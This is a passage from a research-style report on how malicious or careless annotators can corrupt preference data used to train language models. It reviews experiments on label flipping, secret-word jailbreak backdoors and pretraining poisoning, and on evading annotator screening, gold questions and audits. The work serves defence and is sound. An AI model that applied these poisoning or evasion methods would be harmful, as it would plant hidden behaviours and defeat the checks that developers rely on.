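The guarantees also assume good coverage, which is equally demanding and explains why they offer so little protection against concentrated attacks. With full coverage, the bounds of Mandal and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues divide the corrupted share by the coverage of the least represented feature. Suppose one feature records whether a response praises a certain company, and the two responses differ on it in only 2% of comparisons, so its coverage is about 2%. If the attacker also controls 2% of the labels, the ratio is one, and the reward model could get that feature's weight completely wrong while still satisfying the bound.

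The weaker conditions require good coverage only of the behaviour the requester wants the model to learn, or of small departures from it. This is easier to achieve, but the error grows like √ε or faster. No version of the guarantee gives a useful bound for a feature that honest comparisons never contain, such as an odd phrase that appears only in the attacker's prompts, because the feature's coverage is zero and the bound is therefore infinite.

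## Experiments on how much corrupted feedback changes a model

The proofs about reward models don't cover the large neural networks that developers train, so the evidence for these comes from experiments. Researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a public set of preference comparisons, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. Random reversals do little visible damage until they reach tens of percent of the labels. When researchers aimed the false labels at one behaviour, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to change a reward model, and corrupting 3% to 5% was enough to change the language model trained with it.

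### Labels swapped at random

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworker project. DeBERTa has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Gemma-2-2B has two billion. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random and trained each model several times at each level. The main measure was the margin, or how far a model scores the response people preferred above the one they rejected. Wu averaged it over 8,552 test comparisons with unaltered labels.

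According to a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the Bradley–Terry model, random flips would halve the score gap at similar rates, 15% for a 95% preference, 23% for a 75% preference and 25% for a 55% preference. Gemma's figure is higher than all three. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but DeBERTa and Gemma also differ in design, so size may not be the reason. The swaps also added to existing errors, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15% of the original labels.

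The damage depended heavily on which labels Wu swapped. When Wu swapped 30% of labels at random, DeBERTa reversed the clean model's preference on 20% of the test pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins raised this to 23%, while swapping those on the 30% with the smallest margins raised it to 40%, nearly as high as the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random. Wu attributes this to pairs with small margins contributing most to what a reward model learns. Honest mistakes also fall mainly on these pairs, so experiments that spread swaps evenly may understate the damage from both honest error and malice.

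Wu then tested whether the damage affects a model's answers. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. With clean labels, this selection raised the average score by 0.335 points over taking a single response. At 50% swapped labels, the improvement disappeared. The corrupted reward models still gave their own selections higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working. This test is much simpler than reinforcement learning, and it measured quality with Wu's own clean reward model, which shares the biases of the original data.

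### Why an accuracy test misses the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. The model gets a comparison right if it scores the preferred response higher. When 10% of labels were swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and fell to chance only at 50%.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it misses most of the shrinkage in score gaps that random flips cause.

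Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. A test with 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could not reliably detect a drop of 0.9 points.

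Better tests exist, but they require clean models for comparison. When Wu compared five corrupted models with five clean ones, a statistical test detected even 10% corruption. With one model of each kind, a different test detected it 64% of the time. A developer who has bought one dataset usually has no clean model, so they would have no reason to think that an accuracy of 66% should have been 67%.

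Malicious annotators can even raise the measured accuracy if the test comparisons come from the same pool as the training data. Suppose they always favour one company's products and supply 5% of the labels in both sets. A reward model that has learned to favour the company will agree with their test labels, and those agreements will count as correct.

Showing annotators their labels again may not help either, because many might not notice if someone had altered the labels after they were submitted. Wu hired 50 people on Prolific to compare chatbot responses. On four of the 20 comparisons, the next page displayed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain their choice. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. The page showed only one of the two responses, so people using an ordinary annotation tool might notice more often.

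Large errors have gone unnoticed in practice. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### False labels aimed at one behaviour

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated annotators who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a prompt contained a secret word, and to behave normally otherwise. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 of Anthropic's comparisons. The table gives the smaller reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the safer response higher.

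| Share of data corrupted | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the conversations corrupted, or 212 of them, the reward model scored the harmful response higher more than half the time when the secret word was present. The larger reward model gave almost the same results. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even with 10% corrupted, so the usual check would not have revealed the corruption.

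The trained language model was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the data for the behaviour to survive reinforcement learning, for both model sizes. Corrupting 3% was enough if they ran reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, or if all the false labels concerned a single topic, murder. When the labels concerned only murder, the behaviour barely spread to other topics.

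Reinforcement learning is harder to corrupt because annotators no longer judge the responses at that stage. If a language model rarely writes anything harmful, the reward model has few chances to reward harmful responses. But once a model learned the harmful behaviour, reinforcement learning spread it to topics that the false labels did not cover. When Rando and Tramèr instead trained models on the same corrupted data as example answers, without reinforcement learning, the behaviour did not spread to those other topics.

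Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. That may be too optimistic for the project their data came from, where the 20 or so busiest crowdworkers each supplied 4% of the data on average. If the harmlessness comparisons were similarly concentrated, one of those workers could have reached 3%, and two could have reached 5%. But the experiment favored the attackers, because they could write their own prompts, the developer reused those prompts in reinforcement learning, and nobody checked the labels.

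*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, also published in 2023, tested attackers with less power over the data, who could reverse labels but not write prompts. Their goal was to make the model give longer answers, which cost more to produce. After the researchers reversed 5% of the labels, the trained LLaMA-7B model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The reversed labels therefore affected the language model as well as the reward model. The attack needed at least 3% of the labels to be reversed, and failed at 1%.

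The experiment also shows how poorly a reward model's accuracy predicts harm. When the researchers chose the 5% of labels in a way that tried to preserve the model's safety, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When they chose the labels less carefully, accuracy didn't change noticeably, but the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%.

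A second version targeted only questions that began with "How". With the cruder method of choosing labels, the rate of harmful answers to all other questions rose from 8.5% to 19.6%, although the reward model's accuracy on those questions went up slightly. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance may explain part of these differences. They leave open whether a more accurate reward model leads to a safer language model.

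The researchers chose which 5% of labels to reverse from the whole dataset, as an insider with access to the finished file could. Malicious annotators who make up 5% of a pool are not equivalent, because they can reverse only the labels on items they receive. If a fifth of those items suit their purpose, they can make useful reversals on 1% of the dataset, and the attack failed when only 1% of labels were reversed.

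### Newer tests on direct optimization

Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model, so the effect of corrupted feedback has to survive only one stage of training. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues used this method to train three language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They started from the 5% of labels that Wang and colleagues' method would reverse, then calculated a smaller set of reversals that should have nearly the same effect on the model. The second dataset in the table, HH-RLHF, is the one Wu used.

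| Dataset | Model | Extra length with 5% reversed | Reduced share | Extra length with reduced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

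The reduced sets lost some of their effect on the larger dataset, but every model still wrote noticeably longer answers, so a share of 3.5% was enough in these tests. Kusaka and colleagues didn't look for the smallest share that would work, so the minimum may be lower.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, picked labels at random, 7 of 50 (14%) in one experiment and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another, and worked out what model would result from reversing them. They then tested whether their methods, given that model as the target, could find the same labels. In a direct comparison on the 50 labels, both methods found all seven. The researchers chose how many labels to reverse, so these percentages are not estimates of how much corruption an attack needs. The model was a simple one on top of fixed features and didn't write text, so the tests provide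 no evidence about a chatbot's answers.

### A fraction or a fixed number

In the best-known experiment on pretraining, the stage when a language model first learns from a huge collection of text, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. The results above are all percentages, which suggests instead that an attacker needs more false labels for a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to make them write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training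 text for the 600-million-parameter models and only 0.00016% for the largest models.

The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned existing models on example answers. When they raised the number of clean examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed.

The same could be true of preference data only if the number of honest comparisons that contradict the false ones stays small as the dataset grows. Suppose 2% of comparisons mention a certain company, and honest annotators prefer the better response 75% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 200 mention the company, and attackers have to add just over 100 false labels to reverse the preference. In a dataset of a million, they have to add just over 10,000, which is about 1% of the dataset in both cases.

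When attackers target a secret word that no honest annotator uses, no honest labels directly contradict the false ones, so the attackers need only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. If the 212 conversations in Rando and Tramèr's experiment are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the share of comparisons attackers must corrupt falls from about 2% in a dataset of 10,000 to about 0.02% in one of a million.

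The theory for simple linear models fits this distinction. Yang and colleagues prove that each reversed label can shift the training signal by only a limited amount, so attackers need enough reversals to cancel the signal that opposes their target. That signal grows with the dataset only if the new honest comparisons bear on the targeted behaviour. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Nika and co-authors that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

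A fixed number of false labels would also have to be enough to corrupt the language model during reinforcement learning. If a developer draws the same number of prompts from a larger collection, the attackers' prompts come up less often, and the language model has fewer chances to learn the behaviour. A fixed number of false labels might therefore corrupt the reward model but not the finished model.

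Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3% corruption had a weaker effect than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes showed the model more corrupted prompts in total. They conclude that the rate of corruption seems to matter more than the count. The evidence is weak, because showing a model about 1,280 conversations twice is not the same as showing it 2,550 different ones.

In Kusaka and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, the number of reversals used by the reduced attack grew with the dataset, but less than proportionally. The attack used about 3,300 reversals on the smaller dataset and 5,600 on the larger one, which is 1.7 times as many for a dataset 2.2 times the size. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in content and the attacks lengthened the answers by different amounts.

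A proper test would keep the number of false comparisons fixed, perhaps at 250, raise the number of honest ones from 5,000 to 500,000, and train a language model at each size. Souly and colleagues did not test preference data. They wrote in October 2025 that, among the earlier studies they reviewed on attacks against fine-tuning or human feedback, none had measured how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

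The number of malicious people a pool can tolerate depends heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number of them. In NVIDIA's pool, an attack that needs 5% of the labels takes about 320 people. An attack that needs 250 labels, regardless of the dataset's size, takes 8 to 13 people making 19 to 32 judgments each, or at most 0.2% of the pool.

### Whether honest training removes the behaviour

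Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour that poisoned examples had taught a model, at rates that varied with how they had inserted those examples. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive the full process of turning a pretrained model into a chatbot.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks models through fine-tuning and preference training after 0.1% of their pretraining data was corrupted. In one evaluation, a model with four billion parameters showed the hidden behaviour in 1.1% of attempts after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning on examples, 16.4% after Direct Preference Optimization and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. Honest preference training did not remove the behaviour. The rate at the final stage ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% across training runs. A second kind of poisoned text had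 almost no effect at any stage, and clean models never showed the behaviour.

The result suggests that a developer can't rely on a later round of honest comparisons to repair an earlier corrupted round, especially if the honest comparisons don't cover the corrupted topic. But these models learned the behaviour before anyone collected feedback, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of false preference labels would last.

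### Scattered labels and malicious people

In all of these experiments, researchers altered labels in finished datasets rather than recruiting malicious annotators. They usually chose which labels to alter without regard to who had supplied them, so the percentage of corrupted labels doesn't translate directly into a percentage of annotators. If a few annotators supply most of the labels, 5% of annotators could account for most of the data or almost none of it.

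Real annotators also leave a record, so a requester who catches one false label can review everything else the same annotator submitted and remove all of it. The scattered false labels in the experiments can't be traced this way, so the results may exaggerate what malicious annotators could achieve in a well-run project. None of the studies of false preference labels applied the checks that a vendor would normally run before delivery, and Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume no quality checks.

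Ghafouri and colleagues came closest to a test with whole annotators when they filtered out the least consistent ones, but they did not train a model on the remaining labels. We would learn much more about a real pool of annotators from an experiment that reversed every label certain annotators gave on one topic, applied ordinary filters, and then trained a language model.

The models in these experiments are also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, while Wu puts typical production reward models at 7 billion to more than 70 billion. Results are mixed on whether larger models are harder to corrupt. Wu's larger reward model withstood random swaps better than the smaller one, but Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, larger models were no harder to corrupt with the same number of poisoned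 documents, even though they were trained on more clean text.

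## Whether screening and identity checks keep malicious annotators few

Malicious annotators first have to get into the pool, whether an attack needs 5% of a dataset's labels or only 250 labels. Many requesters expect few to succeed. Applicants may have to pass an entry test, show a relevant qualification and prove who they are, and gold questions later catch people who answer badly. If each account belongs to a different person, an attacker has to get many people past all of these checks.

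### What an entry test does to the malicious share

An entry test removes people who can't or won't do the work properly, but a malicious applicant may be able and willing to do it very well. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the test passes half of the honest applicants, 5% of the careless ones and 90% of the malicious ones.

| | Applicants | Number who pass | Share of applicants | Share of the resulting pool |
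|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 780 | 390 | 78% | 93.3% |
| Careless | 200 | 10 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Malicious | 20 | 18 | 2% | 4.3% |

The test more than doubles the malicious share, because nearly everyone it removes is honest or careless. It is still worth using, because it leaves a smaller share of careless annotators. If honest annotators are 75% accurate, this raises the malicious share that a majority vote can tolerate from 27% to about 33%. The honest people who pass are probably also more accurate than those who fail. But a hard test is not evidence that few malicious people got in. The 90% pass rate for malicious applicants is an assumption, though someone who badly wants to join the pool has at least as much reason to prepare as anyone else.

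### Credentials that nobody verified

Requiring a degree makes an attack harder only if someone checks the degree. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which subject experts were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to the report, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by a chatbot. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. Some spammers Scale AI caught returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

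Some of the countermeasures described in the documents were crude. Staff were told in memos to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Supervisors were to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

The only number in Landymore's account is the former manager's recollection that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" on theirs. This isn't a count of accounts Scale AI had flagged, and we can't convert it to a share without knowing the size of the programme. Scale AI told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before delivery. That reply concerns the data customers received, while the former workers described who got into the pool, so both accounts could be largely true.

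People who submit gibberish for money are careless or self-interested, and a vendor can usually detect it. A malicious expert would have faced the same weak entry checks but submitted much better work, which a spam filter would probably have missed.

Scale AI's checks now appear to be stricter. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* describes complaints that the group noyb filed in four European countries in October 2026 about Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. According to the complaints, workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification firm, and up to 19 trackers record details such as keystrokes and mouse movements. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company calls the claims unfounded and says it uses standard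 tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. Such records may help Scale AI notice that a stranger is using an account, but it can't tell from them whether the rightful owner is answering sincerely.

### One person with many accounts

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can nearly always pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Without an authority, a system can require each participant to prove that it has a limited resource, such as computing power. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. And if participants don't all prove this at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for one identity after another, without limit. Online entry tests have this second weakness, because one person can take the test under one name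 on Monday and another on Tuesday.

A vendor that checks identity documents acts as the authority in Douceur's argument. CloudResearch, which supplies survey participants, requires a government identity document and a matching selfie. It says that AI agents can't complete this step. It concedes that an attacker could use stolen identities or compromised accounts, but considers this much harder to do on a large scale. The company sells access to the people it has checked, so it has an interest in that conclusion. AI image generators can also produce convincing pictures of documents that don't exist, so a check that relies on uploaded pictures is weaker than one that compares the details with official records.

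An attacker can also avoid the check by taking over an account whose owner has already passed it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. When he and his colleagues showed pictures of objects to workers with a history of poor data, 96% used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The researchers then interviewed suspected bots by video and found people in other countries, often with little English, who wanted to make money from surveys. A malicious annotator could have bought the same worker IDs.

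A survey by the credit-reporting company TransUnion (2026) suggests that renting out and selling accounts is common in gig work. A quarter of gig workers said they had rented out an account, and 20% said they had sold one. Among millennials, the figures were 31% and 27%. TransUnion sells identity checks to gig platforms, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The survey also counts ride sharing, delivery and caregiving as gig work, along with digital freelancing, so the rate among annotators could be very different.

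If the 20% applied to a pool of 200 annotators, 40 of them would have sold an account at some point. An attacker who bought and used all 40 accounts would control the majority vote on about 10% of items labeled by panels of three, even if every other annotator were perfect. This is a pessimistic case, because the attacker would have to buy every one of those accounts without the requester noticing anything.

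A bought account also comes with its previous owner's record. If that owner was usually right, a rule that weights votes by estimated reliability gives the buyer extra influence from the start. The buyer keeps most of this advantage until the requester has seen enough new answers to revise the estimate.

Even an honest account owner who never shares the account may copy answers from a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) treats this as a growing threat to platforms that promise ID-checked human participants.

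### Gold questions that annotators recognise

Gold questions are expensive because an expert has to answer each one, so requesters reuse a small set. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows how workers could use this repetition to identify gold questions. In the proposed system, each worker installs a browser plug-in that converts every question to a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server counts the fingerprints and warns workers about questions that come up unusually often. Similar questions have similar fingerprints, so changing a few details of a gold question doesn't hide it.

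One of their examples has 2,000 ordinary questions, each shown to three workers, and 100 gold questions. Workers start with a quiz of ten gold questions and then receive pages that each have nine ordinary questions and one gold question. If everyone completes four pages, the job takes about 167 workers, and each gold question appears about 23 times, compared with three for an ordinary question.

Checco and colleagues simulated the attack using records from two real projects in which workers had classified political sentences. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, answered only the questions it marked as gold, and guessed on any gold question it missed. In both projects, the workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70%, the platform's cutoff for rejecting workers. In the first project, workers could finish in a fifth of the original time if the requester used few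 gold questions or collected few answers per item. In the second, which had 230 workers and 76,183 answers, workers would have saved about half their time, and their accuracy on gold questions would have fallen by 4%.

A requester can make the attack harder by using more gold questions. In the example with 2,000 items, if gold questions exceed 16% of the job and workers answer 30 questions each on average, the chance of recognising one is still below 20% after a quarter of the work. But the requester then has to write hundreds of gold questions and pay workers to answer them.

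The attack is also much weaker if few workers take part. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% of workers colluded, they would save almost no time, because they would see too few of the repetitions. But a small malicious group can still identify many gold questions if its members know that the opening quiz contains nothing else. If eight of the 167 workers (5%) share their quizzes, each will recognise about half of the gold questions they meet afterwards. Each page has one gold question among ten items, so a worker who recognises it can lie on the other nine without risk. The requester can prevent this by using different gold questions for the quiz and the later pages.

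A malicious annotator may not need to recognise gold questions to pass. With a pass mark of 70%, someone who knows every answer can lie on a random quarter of the items and still score about 75% on average. The requester can't raise the pass mark much without rejecting many honest annotators, unless the gold questions are very easy. But a malicious annotator can spot very easy questions and answer them correctly.

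### AI agents on survey platforms

A person with 40 bought accounts would have trouble doing the work of 40 people, but AI could do most of it. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys with OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gives each simulated respondent an age, income, education and home state, and remembers earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It simulates mouse movements and types with occasional errors and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct it to skew the results of an opinion poll.

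Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a managed platform. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant over time, check their devices, and look for unusual patterns across accounts. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one coauthor of the reply works for Prolific while another used to advise the company. The objection still seems reasonable for feedback projects in which annotators work for weeks, because forty accounts run by the same model might make the same unusual mistakes, and the vendor would have thousands of answers in which to find them.

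Two preprints from 2026 disagree about how common AI agents already are. Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. These responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool it used. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool with other researchers.

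Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests on seven platforms and found failure rates from 6% to 41%. Of the people they tested in person, 2.4% also failed. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If 2.4% of online humans also fail by mistake, and the tests catch every agent, agents would make up about 4%, 8% and 39% of respondents on those platforms. Some failures may instead come from people who used a chatbot for part of the survey, which would partly explain why the two studies disagree.

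Both studies put Mechanical Turk, one of the two sources of annotators for Anthropic's 2022 project, far behind the others. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in quality between human respondents were a much bigger problem than agents. Platforms that recruit their own participants did best on nearly all measures, and marketplaces that combine participants from many suppliers did worst. The better platforms charged more but cost the least per response of acceptable quality. Choosing workers by reputation may be a poor substitute for choosing a good platform. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, an earlier comparison with about 4,000 participants, approval ratings did not predict data quality.

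These comparisons help estimate how many annotators are careless. One researcher quoted by the Association for Psychological Science expects 5% to 10% of survey responses to be junk, depending on the platform. That many careless annotators would lower the limit on malicious ones only slightly. But a malicious annotator who reads everything carefully would look like an excellent participant in these studies, so we can't use the results to estimate how many such annotators there are.

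### What an audit can prove

A requester who wants to know the quality of a pool can choose annotators at random and check them thoroughly. If a share x of a large pool would fail the check, the probability that n randomly chosen annotators all pass is

(1 − x)ⁿ.

If 1% of the pool would fail the check, the chance that 300 randomly chosen annotators all pass is 4.9%. So if all 300 pass, the requester can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the pool would fail. In general, if n annotators are checked and none fail, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%.

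The limit applies only to people who would fail this check. Prolific's tool, for example, detected all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a test, so it probably misses less than 2.4% of them. But only five AI systems were tested, each completing 25 surveys, and the test doesn't show how well the tool would detect an agent designed to evade it.

The same problem is worse for malicious annotators, who may work hard to pass the audit. If each fails it with probability d, the requester has to divide the upper limit by d.

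| Chance that a malicious annotator fails the audit (d) | Malicious share still possible after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | up to 1% |
| 50% | up to 2% |
| 10% | up to 10% |
| 3% | up to 33% |
| 1% | up to 99% |

If malicious annotators fail the checks only 3% of the time, 300 clean results are consistent with a third of the pool being malicious, which is enough to tie a majority vote when honest accuracy is 75%. The requester has no good way to measure this failure rate, d, without a group of known malicious annotators to test.

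For preference comparisons, d may be very low. An annotator might lie only about one company, which appears in 5% of comparisons. If an expert reviews 20 of their answers, there is a 36% chance that none of them mentions the company. If one does, the expert will find one extra disagreement, but even an honest annotator who agrees with the expert 75% of the time would disagree on about five of the 20.

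The requester can raise d by reviewing the answers an attacker is most likely to falsify, such as all of an annotator's comparisons about one company or one drug. But the requester has to guess the target well, and finding no false answers is evidence only about the topics reviewed.

Checking a random sample of annotators can also miss those who supply most of the labels. If 20 out of 2,000 accounts produce 80% of the labels, a random sample of 300 accounts will include only about three of those 20. The requester should instead check all the busiest accounts, or pick labels at random and check whoever supplied them.

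Finding a small group of malicious annotators takes far more than 300 checks. The attack in the last section that needed 250 false labels took up to 13 of the 6,400 people in NVIDIA's pool. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 13, the requester would have to audit about 1,300 people, even if audits exposed every malicious annotator they covered. The results would also go out of date as new people joined or account owners sold their accounts.

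### When the vendor is compromised

Limits on malicious annotators are usually based on the assumption that each annotator decides independently whether to cheat, but most annotators may work through a single vendor. If each of 200 annotators has an independent 1% chance of being malicious, the malicious share almost never reaches 6%. If an attacker instead has a 1% chance of taking over the vendor that handles all the labels, the malicious share has a 1% chance of being effectively 100%. No aggregation rule helps in that case, even if every annotator is honest.

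An attacker inside the vendor's systems could rewrite labels before delivery, create accounts that were never screened, or send certain items to chosen annotators. They could also change the instructions so that honest annotators produce the bad labels. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider investigation that found 85 project documents open to anyone with the link, some of them editable. The documents included internal instructions and training data for major clients. If someone had changed such instructions to say that answers about medicines should sound reassuring, annotators might have followed them in good faith, and comparing their labels would not have revealed the change because they would have agreed with one another.

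A breach at Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, shows how much data a vendor can lose at once. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that intruders had taken about four terabytes. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, this included the platform's source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and OpenAI continued its projects but looked into whether its training data had leaked.

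These reports describe stolen data, not altered labels, and an intruder who can copy a database can't necessarily change it. But if the hackers' claims are true, the theft could make it easier to get past identity checks at other vendors. Someone with a person's identity document and a video of their face has much of what they need to impersonate them, especially with software that can animate a face.

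A requester can limit the damage from one breach by using several vendors. With five vendors of equal size, an attacker who takes over one of them controls 20% of the labels. If the requester also draws each panel of three from three different vendors, the attacker never has two votes on a panel. This reduces the share of wrong items from about 10% to zero if honest annotators are perfect, but only from 35.2% to 32.5% if they are 75% accurate, because the attacker's vote and one honest mistake are enough for a wrong majority.

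Using several vendors also helps less if the same attack can reach more than one of them. The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that companies use to connect their software to AI models. Attackers published two malicious versions, available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. If three of the five vendors had installed one of those versions, an attacker could have controlled 60% of the labels.

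## Whether pay and independence keep annotators honest

Even if screening can't keep malicious annotators out, most pools would stay well below the limit on them if good work paid more, almost nobody gained from sabotage, and honest people's mistakes were independent, so that they cancelled out in a large vote. Pay does give self-interested annotators a reason to be accurate, but it does little to deter malicious ones, and we know very little about how many people want to do harm. The independence assumption looks weakest, because many annotators now ask a chatbot for the answers.

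### Paying annotators for agreement

A requester can pay bonuses for right answers to gold questions only if right answers exist and someone knows them. Peer prediction avoids this problem by basing each annotator's pay on how their answers compare with other annotators'.

The simplest version of peer prediction pays a bonus whenever two annotators give the same answer. But everyone can then earn the full bonus by always clicking the left-hand response without reading anything. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, describe this as a general problem. Telling the truth is an equilibrium in peer prediction, so no annotator gains by being the only one to stop. But there are other equilibria in which annotators don't tell the truth, and these often pay more.

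Later versions subtract the agreement that annotators would reach without looking at the items. Suppose honest annotators pick the better response 75% of the time, and it appears on the left in half of the items. Two honest annotators then agree on the same item 62.5% of the time, while their answers on two different items match 50% of the time. The requester pays for the difference of 12.5 percentage points. If everyone always clicks left, both rates are 100% and nobody earns anything. Someone who guesses at random also earns nothing on average.

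This still rewards anything annotators have in common, even if it is unrelated to quality. If they all pick the longer response, they agree on every comparison, while their answers on different comparisons match only half the time, assuming the longer response is equally likely to be on either side. The difference is 50 points, which earns them four times as much as reading carefully would.

Annotators comparing two responses have preferences of varying strength but can usually report only A or B. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, a 2025 paper, shows that payment rules can fail to keep people truthful in this situation, even if they work when judgments are simply yes or no. For example, an annotator who finds B slightly better but expects most colleagues to choose A may earn more by choosing A too.

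### Payments that allow for malicious annotators

Most work on peer prediction assumes everyone wants to be paid. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) allows a share α of participants to be adversaries, who may collude and report anything. Everyone else tries to earn as much as possible.

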